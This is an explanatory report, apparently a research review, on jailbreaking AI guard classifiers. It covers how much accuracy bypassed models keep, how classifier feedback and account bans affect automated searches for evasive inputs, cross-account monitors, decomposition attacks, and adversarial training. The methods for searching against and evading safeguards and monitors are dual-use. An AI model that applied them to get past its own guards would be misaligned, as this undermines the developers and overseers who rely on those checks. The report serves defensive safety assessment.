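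Nikolić and colleagues tested whether the refusal training itself had made the models worse, and found that the loss of accuracy came from the bypasses. Accuracy returned to normal when they simply cancelled the instruction to refuse, and models that had learned to refuse mathematics did as well as before on questions about social science and the humanities.

They found no clear relation between how often a bypass worked and how much it reduced accuracy. Harder mathematics problems didn't lead to a larger loss either. Larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, across Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, though later work disputes this last finding.

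The question format affects how high the tax can go. The biology questions were multiple choice with four options, so a model that guesses blindly still gets about 25% right. For a model that normally scores 79%, dropping to 25% is a tax of 68%, and the tax could hardly go higher. Mathematics problems have no such floor, because a random number is almost never the answer. This may partly explain why the 92% drop occurred in mathematics.

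The tax also combines two kinds of failure. Some bypasses rewrite the text around a question and may damage the question itself. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the core of the question alone, but it may not always have done so. If it changed the question, the guarded model would have answered a different one, perhaps correctly, and been marked wrong. That loss should be counted with the failures to understand the request, and a more capable guarded model couldn't repair it.

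### Lower losses in stronger models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less as models improve. The study applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and related science. It tested the strongest model, Opus 4.6, at both its normal setting and maximum reasoning effort. The mean loss of accuracy was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. The published accuracies give mean losses of 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6 at its normal setting.

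The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all 28 bypasses. The losses are calculated from these figures. The second column shows how many points the models gain on each test when they reason before answering, without any bypass.

| Test | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, bypassed | Loss | Opus 4.6 (max), normal | Opus 4.6 (max), bypassed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
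| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 1.1 | 82.2 | 55.1 | 33.0 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 2.3 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 6.8 | 53.7 | 37.5 | 30.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| Virology (VCT Text) | 7.5 | 47.9 | 32.7 | 31.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 | 6.3 |
| Gene cloning (CloningScenarios) | 17.2 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 31.1 | 97.0 | 73.2 | 24.5 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 24.7 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 92.4 | 87.3 | 5.5 |

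Most of the remaining tax on Opus 4.6 comes from one test, the cloning questions. Without it, the mean loss would be 3.5% instead of 7.7%. The test also seems to be small, since all of its baseline scores fit a set of 33 questions, where each question is worth three points.

The cloning test also shows why remaining accuracy matters more than percentage loss when assessing risk. At its normal setting, Opus 4.6 fell from 75.8% to 62.7%, a loss of 17%. With maximum effort it fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a loss of 25%. The percentage loss was larger at maximum effort, but an attacker would still get more correct answers. On all five tests, the bypassed Opus 4.6 at maximum effort outscored Sonnet 4.5 working normally.

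One study found that more capable models lose less accuracy under a bypass, and the other found that they don't. Both may be right about the bypasses they used. Many of those in the Anthropic study disguise the wording of a question, so the model has to decode it before it can answer. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found a strong correlation (0.79) between decoding the question successfully and answering accurately. The strongest of the three could decode disguises that the weakest could not. Capability helps with decoding, but it wouldn't help if the bypass had damaged the question, which may have happened in some of the 2025 experiments.

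The two studies also measured slightly different things. Nikolić and colleagues excluded unanswered questions, whereas Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over the whole test, so a failure to answer raises the tax they report. The later study also had no refusals to overcome, because its questions were harmless and the models would have answered them anyway. The bypass only added to the work of answering. The first study tested mainly Llama models and the second mainly Claude models, and nobody seems to have run both sets of bypasses on the same models.

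*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports the effect of editing four models' internal numbers to suppress refusal. These were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The edit typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, although earlier work had found almost no loss for ordinary chat models. An outsider who only sends requests can't make this edit, so we can infer little about guards from the result. But it is a reason not to assume that every kind of bypass reduces performance less with every new kind of model.

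### What the averages leave out

An attacker who can choose freely among bypasses will use the one that reduces the model's accuracy least. Suppose, with invented figures, that three bypasses reduce accuracy by 2%, 20% and 50%. The mean loss is 24%, but the attacker loses only 2%. If the guard blocks the first two, the loss rises to 50%. The relevant loss is therefore that of the bypasses that get through, and most of the 28 in the Anthropic study don't defeat the company's current classifiers. The exception that most concerned Zhu and colleagues was an automated black-box search. It evaded deployed classifiers with almost no loss of accuracy, and its more evasive results reduced accuracy no more than its less evasive ones.

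Han and colleagues' altered network floods lost more than a third of their bandwidth, because the property that made the attack detectable also made it effective. With language, a request and its disguise can be more separate. If a model can recognise the added text as irrelevant and answer the underlying question, an input that evades the guard better needn't get a worse answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest this explanation but haven't tested it.

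The study's design may have made the tax look smaller than it would be in practice. The questions were multiple-choice, so the model only had to pick the answer from a list. In half of the question formats, the options appeared in ordinary text after the disguised question, so a model that had only partly understood the question could use them to work out what it was about. Someone who really wanted help would have no such list and would need a full written answer.

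Zhu and colleagues put each question in ten different ways and used the best result for each bypass and test. This also favours the attacker, but it's realistic because a determined attacker would experiment too. No single way was best in more than about a fifth of cases. They treated the baseline the same way, so the comparison is fair, but an attacker who used only one format would see a larger drop in performance than these figures show.

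The main limits, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, are that they tested only one family of models and used harmless biology questions instead of the harmful ones the bypasses were meant for. They assume that the loss would be similar on harmful questions. That seems plausible for the loss caused by the effort of decoding a disguise, since that effort doesn't depend on the subject. It's less certain for a model that has learned to avoid a subject, which might give vaguer or more cautious answers even after it has started to reply.

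### Longer tasks

The function view predicts the largest losses on long technical work. There is less evidence on such work, but it supports the view more strongly. Averaged over all the models, the loss in accuracy was 21.8% on the advanced science questions, where reasoning helps most, and 12.0% on the biosecurity questions, where it hardly helps. Bypasses that added more text also reduced accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues suggest that dealing with the bypass takes effort away from reasoning, and that small mistakes then build up.

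They call the pattern suggestive because there were only five tests. For three of the models, ranking the tests by gain from reasoning gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). For Haiku 4.5, which lost heavily on every test, the correlation was only 0.30. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the setting that would be most useful to an attacker, the correlation calculated from the table is 0.6, because the model lost little on the advanced science questions.

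Simple arithmetic shows how a small tax could become a large one. Suppose a project has $n$ steps, all of them must be right, and a bypass costs a share $t$ of the accuracy on each. The share of successful projects that is lost is then

$$1 - (1 - t)^n.$$

If the tax lowers accuracy by 8% at each step, a ten-step project is 57% less likely to succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 35% of such projects normally and 15% after the bypass. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody notices or corrects them. Completion rates would be higher if the model checked its own work or a person could see that a step had failed. Still, a tax that looks negligible on one question may matter over a whole project.

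Zhu and colleagues ran one preliminary test of this sort. An agent based on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals had to complete open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating parts of the work to other agents. It normally scored 58.6%. Under nine of the bypasses, its score fell by 40% on average, which would bring it to about 35%. The same model's score fell by only 8% to 15% on the single questions.

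It would be a mistake to treat the 40% as a safe margin, because the researchers adapted the bypasses from single questions to agents in one of many possible ways, and an attacker with more time might find one that degrades the agents' work less. On the other hand, the agents often dropped the disguise partway through, so a monitor would have seen that part of the work in plain text. Keeping up the disguise throughout might have degraded the work more. The test had 30 tasks for each bypass, and Zhu and colleagues don't regard it as a measurement of what a skilled attacker could achieve.

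### Usefulness and safety cases

Even a correct answer is useful only if the sender couldn't easily have got it elsewhere. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity bypasses accounts for this by scoring the gain in capability against the tools available at the time. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been severe if it had led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The model's answer would be equally accurate in both cases, and the jailbreak tax the same.

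The tax therefore covers less than a developer needs to know before releasing a model. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on the argument, in a safety case, that the guard can be imperfect because anyone who gets past it will receive degraded answers. They recommend that risk assessments make no allowance for degraded answers unless somebody has tested the particular combination of model, bypass and task.

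The evidence supports that advice for single questions. The strongest model's mean loss in performance was small, and an attacker can look for a bypass that causes a smaller loss than the mean. For long tasks, the advice is more a matter of caution, because the only measurement found a substantial loss. That measurement was a preliminary test on one model, though, so it can't show that the loss will occur when a safety case depends on it.

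No published study appears to have measured how much accuracy a bypass takes away from models newer than Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass for Claude Fable 5.1, but that finding rates the worst bypass known so far and doesn't measure how much accuracy the model keeps when a lesser one succeeds. If the trend from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 has continued, newer models will lose even less accuracy on short questions. Whether the loss on long tasks is shrinking at the same rate is unknown, because data exist for only one model.

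## What a deployed classifier reveals, and what searching against it costs

The accuracy a model keeps after a bypass matters only once someone has found one. The chance of finding one depends on how much each result reveals about the classifier and how many tries the operator allows before intervening.

### Four kinds of feedback

A guard gives a searcher the most information when it returns a probability. Suppose a guard blocks every request that it rates more than 50% likely to be harmful, and it rates one request at 97%. Three altered versions get 98%, 91% and 96%. The guard would block all three, but the searcher can use the probabilities as fitness scores and build on the 91% version, which came closest to passing.

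A label is coarser, though Qwen3Guard's three labels can still show some progress, such as when a request moves from "unsafe" to "controversial". With only two labels, the three versions above are all "harmful" and have equal fitness scores.

A block looks much like a two-way label but gives the sender even less information, because the sender sees only the whole system's response. A refusal may come from the guard or from the model behind it. If the sender can't tell which, a candidate that got past the guard may still look like a failure.

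If the classifier gives no feedback, the searcher cannot compute a fitness score from it. The searcher has to use a surrogate classifier instead and hope that the result transfers, as Han and colleagues' attacker did with network traffic.

When a classifier returns the same verdict for every candidate, all three of the methods that intrusion-detection researchers use stall. In a genetic algorithm with roulette-wheel selection, candidates with equal scores have equal chances of being selected, so survivors are chosen at random and the population drifts. In a particle swarm, no member ever improves on its best position, so the swarm is pulled towards arbitrary starting points. A GAN's discriminator learns nothing that separates one altered input from another, because every altered input is labelled "harmful".

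The earlier ten-word text, with four substitutes for each word, has 9,765,624 altered versions. Suppose exactly one of them passes. If the guard returns a probability that drops whenever a word is right, regardless of the others, the searcher can settle the words one at a time in about 40 queries. If the guard returns only verdicts, every version but one gets the same answer, and trying them in random order takes about 4.9 million queries on average. Real guards lie between these extremes, because words interact and usually more than one version passes.

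### Where detectors and guards fall on this scale

| What the searcher receives | Intrusion detectors | Guard classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | Alhajjar and colleagues' four voters; You and colleagues' detectors during training | A developer testing its own guard |
| A label | Lin and colleagues' detectors | An operator that shows users Qwen3Guard's labels |
| Block or no block | A detector that cuts off traffic automatically | An ordinary chatbot |
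| Nothing | Han and colleagues' detectors; Alhajjar and colleagues' other seven classifiers | A monitor that reads conversations afterwards |

Much of the research on intrusion detectors falls in the top two rows, while Apruzzese and colleagues place most real detectors in the bottom row. Deployed guards fall in between, so evasion rates that researchers obtained with access to a classifier's probabilities are weak evidence of what a chatbot user could do.

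Ennaji and colleagues rate types of attack on intrusion detectors by how feasible they are outside the laboratory. They give querying the target a low rating because it is slow and easy to detect, and transfer from a surrogate a medium rating because the surrogate may not match the target. They give a high rating to random and other methods that don't need the detector's internals, although their table lists "extensive sampling" among the drawbacks of these methods. The low and high ratings are hard to reconcile, because unless a random or evolutionary search runs on a surrogate, each sample is also a query to the target, which defenders can detect just as easily.

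The operator of a guard decides how much to reveal, and honest users deserve an explanation when it blocks their requests. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 block a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The notice keeps people from mistaking the weaker model's answer for Fable 5's, but it also clearly shows a searcher whether each attempt was blocked. Hiding the switch would inconvenience the few people running such searches, but it would mislead a great many other users.

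### How Anthropic built and tested its classifiers

Both generations of Constitutional Classifiers come with unusually full figures on testing and cost. To train the first, Sharma and colleagues had a model that was not trained to refuse write requests and answers for every category in the constitution. They expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples, applying known jailbreak techniques, and using a language model to generate further attacks. Outside contractors supplied harmless text. The constitution's permitted categories are essential because a classifier trained only on what is forbidden refuses too much.

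This method lets the developer change a guard's scope by rewriting its rules. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks describing harmless uses in the constitution and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the switch.

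For the human trial of the first generation, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The most successful participant, across all their reports, got answers as detailed as the unguarded model's to six of the questions.

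The system that withstood this trial was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to sell it. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but its rules covered only chemical weapons, and it was tested on a stored collection of attacks instead of people who could adapt to it. The human trial therefore tested a different system from the one with acceptable increases in refusals and computation.

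A year later, Cunningham and colleagues closed that gap by having people attack the same system whose costs they measured. The table compares their final system with three earlier designs. A bypass counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The rates per 100,000 attempts are calculated from the published counts.

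| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

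The final system takes about a fortieth of the compute that the single exchange classifier does. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. People attacked the system for an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody found a bypass that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail.

The fall in cost is too large to doubt. The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on one bypass. If the final system had been no better than the older pair, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk bypasses in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. This estimate assumes that bypasses occur independently and at a steady rate, which is generous because testers learn as they go. The questions and rewards also changed between trials.

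Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the first paper's 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of the older pair of classifiers refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new architecture can't account for most of the improvement. The 0.05% also includes requests the system was right to refuse, so mistaken refusals affect at most one request in 2,000.

According to a footnote in the same paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools. Hours of paid human testing are therefore weaker evidence of how well a design resists a specialist who automates the search.

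### Hundreds of thousands of queries

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000. The search's only feedback was whether each request was blocked, and it ran on accounts exempt from bans. Random search had failed even against basic classifiers.

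Hiding the probability does not by itself protect a guard, but it does seem to make a search require many queries and considerable expertise. The 660,000 queries are more than three times as many as all the attempts in the human trial of Anthropic's final system. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with UK AISI's help. UK AISI points out that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled people with smaller query budgets.

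The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can solve the problem, and advises operators to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Anthropic and OpenAI saw the results before publication. Both developed countermeasures and are working with the institute to test them further.

The exemption from bans leaves open what the search would have cost an outsider. An invented example gives a rough idea. Let $q$ be the number of queries, $s$ the share that the guard flags, and $b$ the number of flags after which the operator closes an account. The search then uses up

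$$\frac{q \times s}{b}$$

accounts. If the guard flags half of 660,000 queries and accounts close after 100 flags, that is 330,000 / 100 = 3,300 accounts. Each lasts for about 200 queries, or 0.03% of the search. Closing accounts after ten flags would raise the number to 33,000, and a method that needed a tenth of the queries would bring it back down to 3,300.

Whether 3,300 accounts is a lot depends on who is searching. Somebody working alone would struggle to open that many, especially if each needed its own phone number or payment card, but organisations have managed far more. Miller (2026) reports in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* that Anthropic accused three AI companies of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, through more than 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. The comparison slightly overstates what a searcher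 could do, because a search for bypasses repeatedly triggers the guard, while requests made to copy a model's general abilities need not.

The limit of 100 flags would hardly affect most honest users. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, an average user would reach it after 200,000 requests. But refusals aren't spread evenly across users. If a guard flagged 5% of a toxicologist's requests, the toxicologist would lose the account after 2,000 requests, perhaps within a few months.

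A wide safety margin like Fable 5's makes it harder to get a harmful request through, but it also makes account closures less precise because each flag is weaker evidence of bad intent. An operator that closed accounts by counting all flags would shut out students and security staff along with attackers. If it counted only flags on clearly dangerous requests, a cautious searcher would use up fewer accounts than the formula predicts.

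### What closing accounts can and can't do

Operators close accounts in large numbers. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans from January to June 2026, about eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The 3,300 accounts in the hypothetical search would be 0.03% of the newer total. The figures aren't broken down by reason, and they include people in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, so they are evidence that Anthropic can ban accounts at this scale, but not that it catches people running such searches.

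People appealed against roughly 3.5% of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals in the earlier period and 42,000 after 398,000 in the later one. The rise suggests that mistaken bans became more common or that reviewers became more lenient.

The person using an account may also not be its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an attacker who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Because this kind of misuse happens under a legitimate customer's name, the attacker doesn't need to open new accounts, and a ban also cuts off the victim.

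A guard screens only the traffic that the operator sends through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and none of them needed to search for inputs that evade those classifiers.

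### Connecting requests across accounts

The institute advises more than counting flags per account. If the operator can recognise that 3,300 accounts belong to the same search, it can close them together, perhaps long before the search ends.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to detect attack campaigns spread across conversations and accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each conversation a suspicion score. The system then groups conversations with similar content, whichever account they come from. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads its conversations together and decides whether they form one campaign. Only a small share of traffic is reviewed this way, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

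The monitor was tested on cyberattacks split among several accounts and mixed with harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% at a similar rate of false alarms. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the first monitor caught 66% and the second caught 55%, with false alarms on about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

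The new monitor is better in both settings, but its false alarms are a serious obstacle. An operator handling a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse nearly 15,000 of them. Real traffic also contains far more than a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large. At such rates, the monitor looks more useful for choosing conversations for staff to review than for blocking them automatically.

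Six testers attacked the monitor for two months, making over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. Brown and colleagues were surprised that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, which it did because people reused variants of the same attempt after switching accounts. A genetic algorithm should be at least as easy to catch, since it makes new candidates by recombining and slightly changing old ones. Nobody appears to have tested this on a guard, though, and Brown and colleagues warn that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still hide evidence.

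Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They study attackers who split a harmful task into individually harmless requests, send them from accounts the operator can't connect, and combine the answers elsewhere. They prove that if such an attacker can retry after a block, no monitor using only the visible requests can both stop the attack and keep false refusals low.

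If an attacker's requests look exactly like other people's, a monitor that is allowed to refuse only 1% of harmless requests can refuse only about 1% of the attacker's. If a task takes four requests, all four get through on the first attempt about 96% of the time (0.99⁴), and retrying a refused request usually works.

The experiments are consistent with the proof. Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and more than 11,000 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many harmless requests. An attacker who learned from being blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed plan.

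The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Brown and colleagues assume that the parts of an attack resemble one another enough for a computer to group them, and their monitor does worse as ordinary traffic dilutes this evidence. Sun and colleagues let the operator use all such resemblances, but their attacker's requests also resemble those of honest users, so grouping similar requests does not show which ones belong to an attack.

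Someone searching for an evasive version of a forbidden request is more like the attackers in the first paper. The request is harmful from the start, most early candidates trigger the guard, and the candidates resemble one another more than they resemble anything an honest user would send. The impossibility proof therefore doesn't apply directly to this search. It would apply more closely if the search ran on a surrogate and sent only a few finished candidates to the real guard, because there would be few queries to group.

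Sun and colleagues propose remedies that are mostly outside the classifier: reliable ways to link accounts to people, a cost for each new identity, and control over how people use the answers. The first two would directly make the 3,300 accounts more expensive. They would also reduce everyone else's privacy somewhat and make the service harder to access for people without the right documents.

### The developer's tester and the outsider

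A developer's own tester, who sees every score and never loses an account, faces almost none of these obstacles. Most published tests give the tester some of these advantages. Sharma and colleagues told participants which of their answers had reached the required level of detail and let them try once more. Brown and colleagues' testers could see the monitor's scores and reset its memory. UK AISI's search received only the feedback an outsider would get but did not risk being banned, so it tested whether hiding the score is enough, but not the effect of bans.

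Skilled testers with such access can find jailbreaks quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute found a single-turn jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

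If a tester with privileged access finds evasive inputs, the developer learns that such inputs exist and that a search can find them, but not how likely an outsider is to find them. For example, a tester who sees the classifier's probabilities might succeed after 2,000 queries, while an outsider who sees only whether each input was blocked might need 200,000 or never succeed.

A failed search is better evidence about what outsiders can do than a successful one, within limits. If a search fails with scores and unlimited queries, the same search is unlikely to do better with less access. But an outsider may use a different method, and only one of many outsiders has to succeed. Once someone publishes a working bypass, anyone can use it with a single query until the developer repairs the guard, however much effort the original search took.

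Anthropic's draft severity scale scores how easily an attacker could obtain a technique. A bypass that is already public gets the highest score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester has kept confidential, gets zero. The score reflects availability on the day of the assessment and can rise quickly if the technique is published.

Tests with full access also may not reliably rank guards by how well they resist outsiders. Two guards could block the same requests but return different probabilities. The first guard's probabilities fall gradually as a request becomes better disguised, while the second returns 99% until a request passes. A search that reads the probabilities will defeat the first guard much sooner, but the two guards are identical to an outsider who sees only whether a request is blocked.

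A developer can recover some of the missing information from its test log. If the log contains every query and verdict, the developer can work out when its rules would have closed the tester's account and how many accounts the whole search would have used. This is only an estimate, because an outsider who expected bans would search differently. But an operator can judge its exposure better from a result like "660,000 queries and 3,300 accounts" than from an evasion rate.

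## Whether examples found by search make a classifier stronger

Developers use evasive inputs to measure how a guard fails and then as training data to repair it. A search that suits one purpose may not suit the other. For example, a search that keeps finding the same weakness can produce a high evasion rate, but training on its results may improve the classifier very little.

### What a passed or failed test shows

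Han and colleagues describe two ways to assess how well a detector withstands altered attacks. A mathematical proof can establish a lower limit on how many it withstands, but this takes too much computation for real systems. An attack establishes an upper limit. If a search finds evasive versions of 30 out of 100 malicious inputs, the classifier withstands at most 70, and a better search might lower that number. Only evasive versions that still work count against the classifier, so if 20 of the 30 can no longer do harm, the limit goes back up to 90.

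A search that finds nothing leaves the upper limit at 100. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) give an example from Android malware in *REPLICANT*. They trained a random forest to withstand one attack, which then succeeded on only 7.8% of malicious apps. A second attack, which chose from the same set of changes, succeeded on 77.4%. A developer who had run only the first attack would have thought the detector was nearly fixed.

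The search budget matters too. With a fixed budget, the second attack found hardly any new evasive apps after five rounds of retraining the detector. When McFadden and colleagues doubled the attack's training budget every five rounds, it kept finding new ones through all fifteen rounds.

### Training on the worst case

**Adversarial training** means training a classifier on evasive inputs with their correct labels. The standard form combines two optimisation problems:

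$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training example, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the classifier $f$. The loss $L$ is a penalty that grows as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label, and $\Phi(x)$ is again the set of changes the searcher may make. The inner part searches for the permitted version of $x$ with the highest penalty. The outer part adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average penalty on those versions. The two steps alternate because each adjustment can change which version has the highest penalty.

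Adversarial training takes eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Many researchers use a variant that needs less computation, in which they generate a batch of evasive inputs, add it to the original data and retrain.

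The result depends heavily on $\Phi(x)$, which restricts the search to inputs that still work. Suppose a detector gives a piece of ransomware a 95% probability of being malicious. Deleting the code that encrypts files would lower this to 1%, but the program would no longer work. Adding harmless code would lower it to 30% and keep the program working. An unrestricted search picks the deletion because it lowers the probability more. Training the classifier on this example helps it catch a program that no attacker would send, and it may still miss the working version.

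In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) argue that the search should cover every change an attacker can make and no others. They also cite earlier work in which training on one kind of change left a model more vulnerable to other kinds.

Restricting the search to working inputs can make it much slower. In experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, making one altered version of a malicious Windows program took 45 seconds with a method that edits the program file and 0.002 seconds with one that freely changes the program's row of features. At those rates, the first method makes about 80 examples in an hour and the second makes 1.8 million.

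Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether less realistic examples, which take less compute to generate, can protect classifiers against realistic attacks. They hardened classifiers for text, botnet traffic and Windows malware with both kinds of example, then attacked them with the more realistic methods. The less realistic examples gave effective protection for botnet traffic, helped somewhat for text, and didn't help for malware. Generating more of them didn't change these results. They explain that less realistic examples help when they move an input in the same direction as the realistic attack and about as far. For malware, the examples moved it in other directions and not nearly as far.

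The label "realistic" fits only one of the three test attacks well. The malware attack edited real objects and aimed to keep them working, and training on the examples that took little compute to generate failed to protect the classifier against it. The botnet attack changed rows of numbers under a set of rules, and the text attack was the greedy synonym search that often changed the meaning of reviews.

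### Retraining on altered text

Morris and colleagues used both versions of that synonym attack to make training data. From 9,595 film reviews, the attack produced 7,382 evasive reviews under its original loose rules and 825 under the strict ones. They retrained BERT on the original reviews plus each set separately, and averaged the results over five runs. The loose set slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, and the strict set slightly raised it.

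Wrong labels may be part of the reason. In one review, the attack replaced "hardly memorable" with "just memorable", and the classifier's output changed from negative to positive. Retraining on such a review teaches the classifier to label the new wording negative, though many readers would also take it as positive. But the loose set was nine times as large as the strict set. It made up 43% of the training data once added, compared with 8% for the strict set, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples' quality from that of their number.

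Morris and colleagues found that retraining BERT on either set of examples did not make it significantly harder to fool. They ran both attacks again on the retrained models, so the searches could adapt to them. The team that devised the synonym attack had earlier reported that retraining on its examples did improve robustness. Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied a lot between training runs, and suggest that the earlier team may have trained one model of each kind and seen an improvement by chance.

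### Removing the features an attack exploits

Han and colleagues compared three defences for the detector Kitsune on all six of their traffic sets:

- **Retraining:** they retrained the classifier on 80% of the evasive rows their attack had produced, with correct labels, and kept the other 20% for testing.
- **Ordinary feature selection:** a standard statistical method chose the 80% of features most useful for detection, and they dropped the rest.
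- **Adversarial feature reduction:** they simulated their own attack, measured how far it pushed each feature towards the evasive values it was aiming for, and deleted the fifth of the features that it could push most easily.

Retraining on examples found by search helped little and unevenly. Han and colleagues explain that retraining makes evasive examples harder to find but leaves in place the features that an attacker can easily manipulate. Ordinary feature selection did better on some traffic. Deleting the exploitable features cut evasion by more than 50% in most cases. This defence kept the same share of features as ordinary selection, so its advantage came from which features it removed.

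The deletions had little effect on the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The score changed by no more than 5% under any of the defences. An earlier finding partly explains why so few deletions could help so much. Kitsune sorts its features into groups, and the 10% of features that the attack exploited most were spread across more than half of those groups.

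Evasion remained common even so. Before the deletions, the attack had got nearly all of the botnet traffic past Kitsune, so halving that rate would still let about half of it through. Han and colleagues chose which features to delete by simulating the same attack they then used in the test, and they report no test with an attacker who knew which features were gone. Such an attacker could concentrate on the remaining features. For their port scan, knowing the undefended detector's features had nearly tripled the evasion rate.

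### Malware detectors trained on working variants

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened a type of classifier that a well-known commercial antivirus product uses. The classifier reads a report of what a program does in a sandbox (an isolated test computer), such as which files it opens and which commands it runs. Their attack used reinforcement learning to choose changes to these reports. It could add entries and replace most existing ones but never remove any, because making a program do less usually means rewriting it. They attacked and retrained the classifier fifteen times. For comparison, they trained it on examples from a search that ignored what real programs can do.

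| Training | Evasion with up to 1,000 changes | Evasion with up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasive examples | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Unrestricted changes | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Feasible changes only | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The budgets are generous, since an average report has only about 1,000 entries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the hardened classifier. They trained a new attack against it from scratch, and used programs they had held back from training. Testing with the old attack would have shown only that the classifier had learned to recognise the kind of inputs that attack tends to produce.

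The zero result comes from a narrow test. The malware came from just three families. The attack edited reports instead of programs, because running every altered program for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for the reports. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues checked by hand, on a few real runs, that programs could make such changes and still work.

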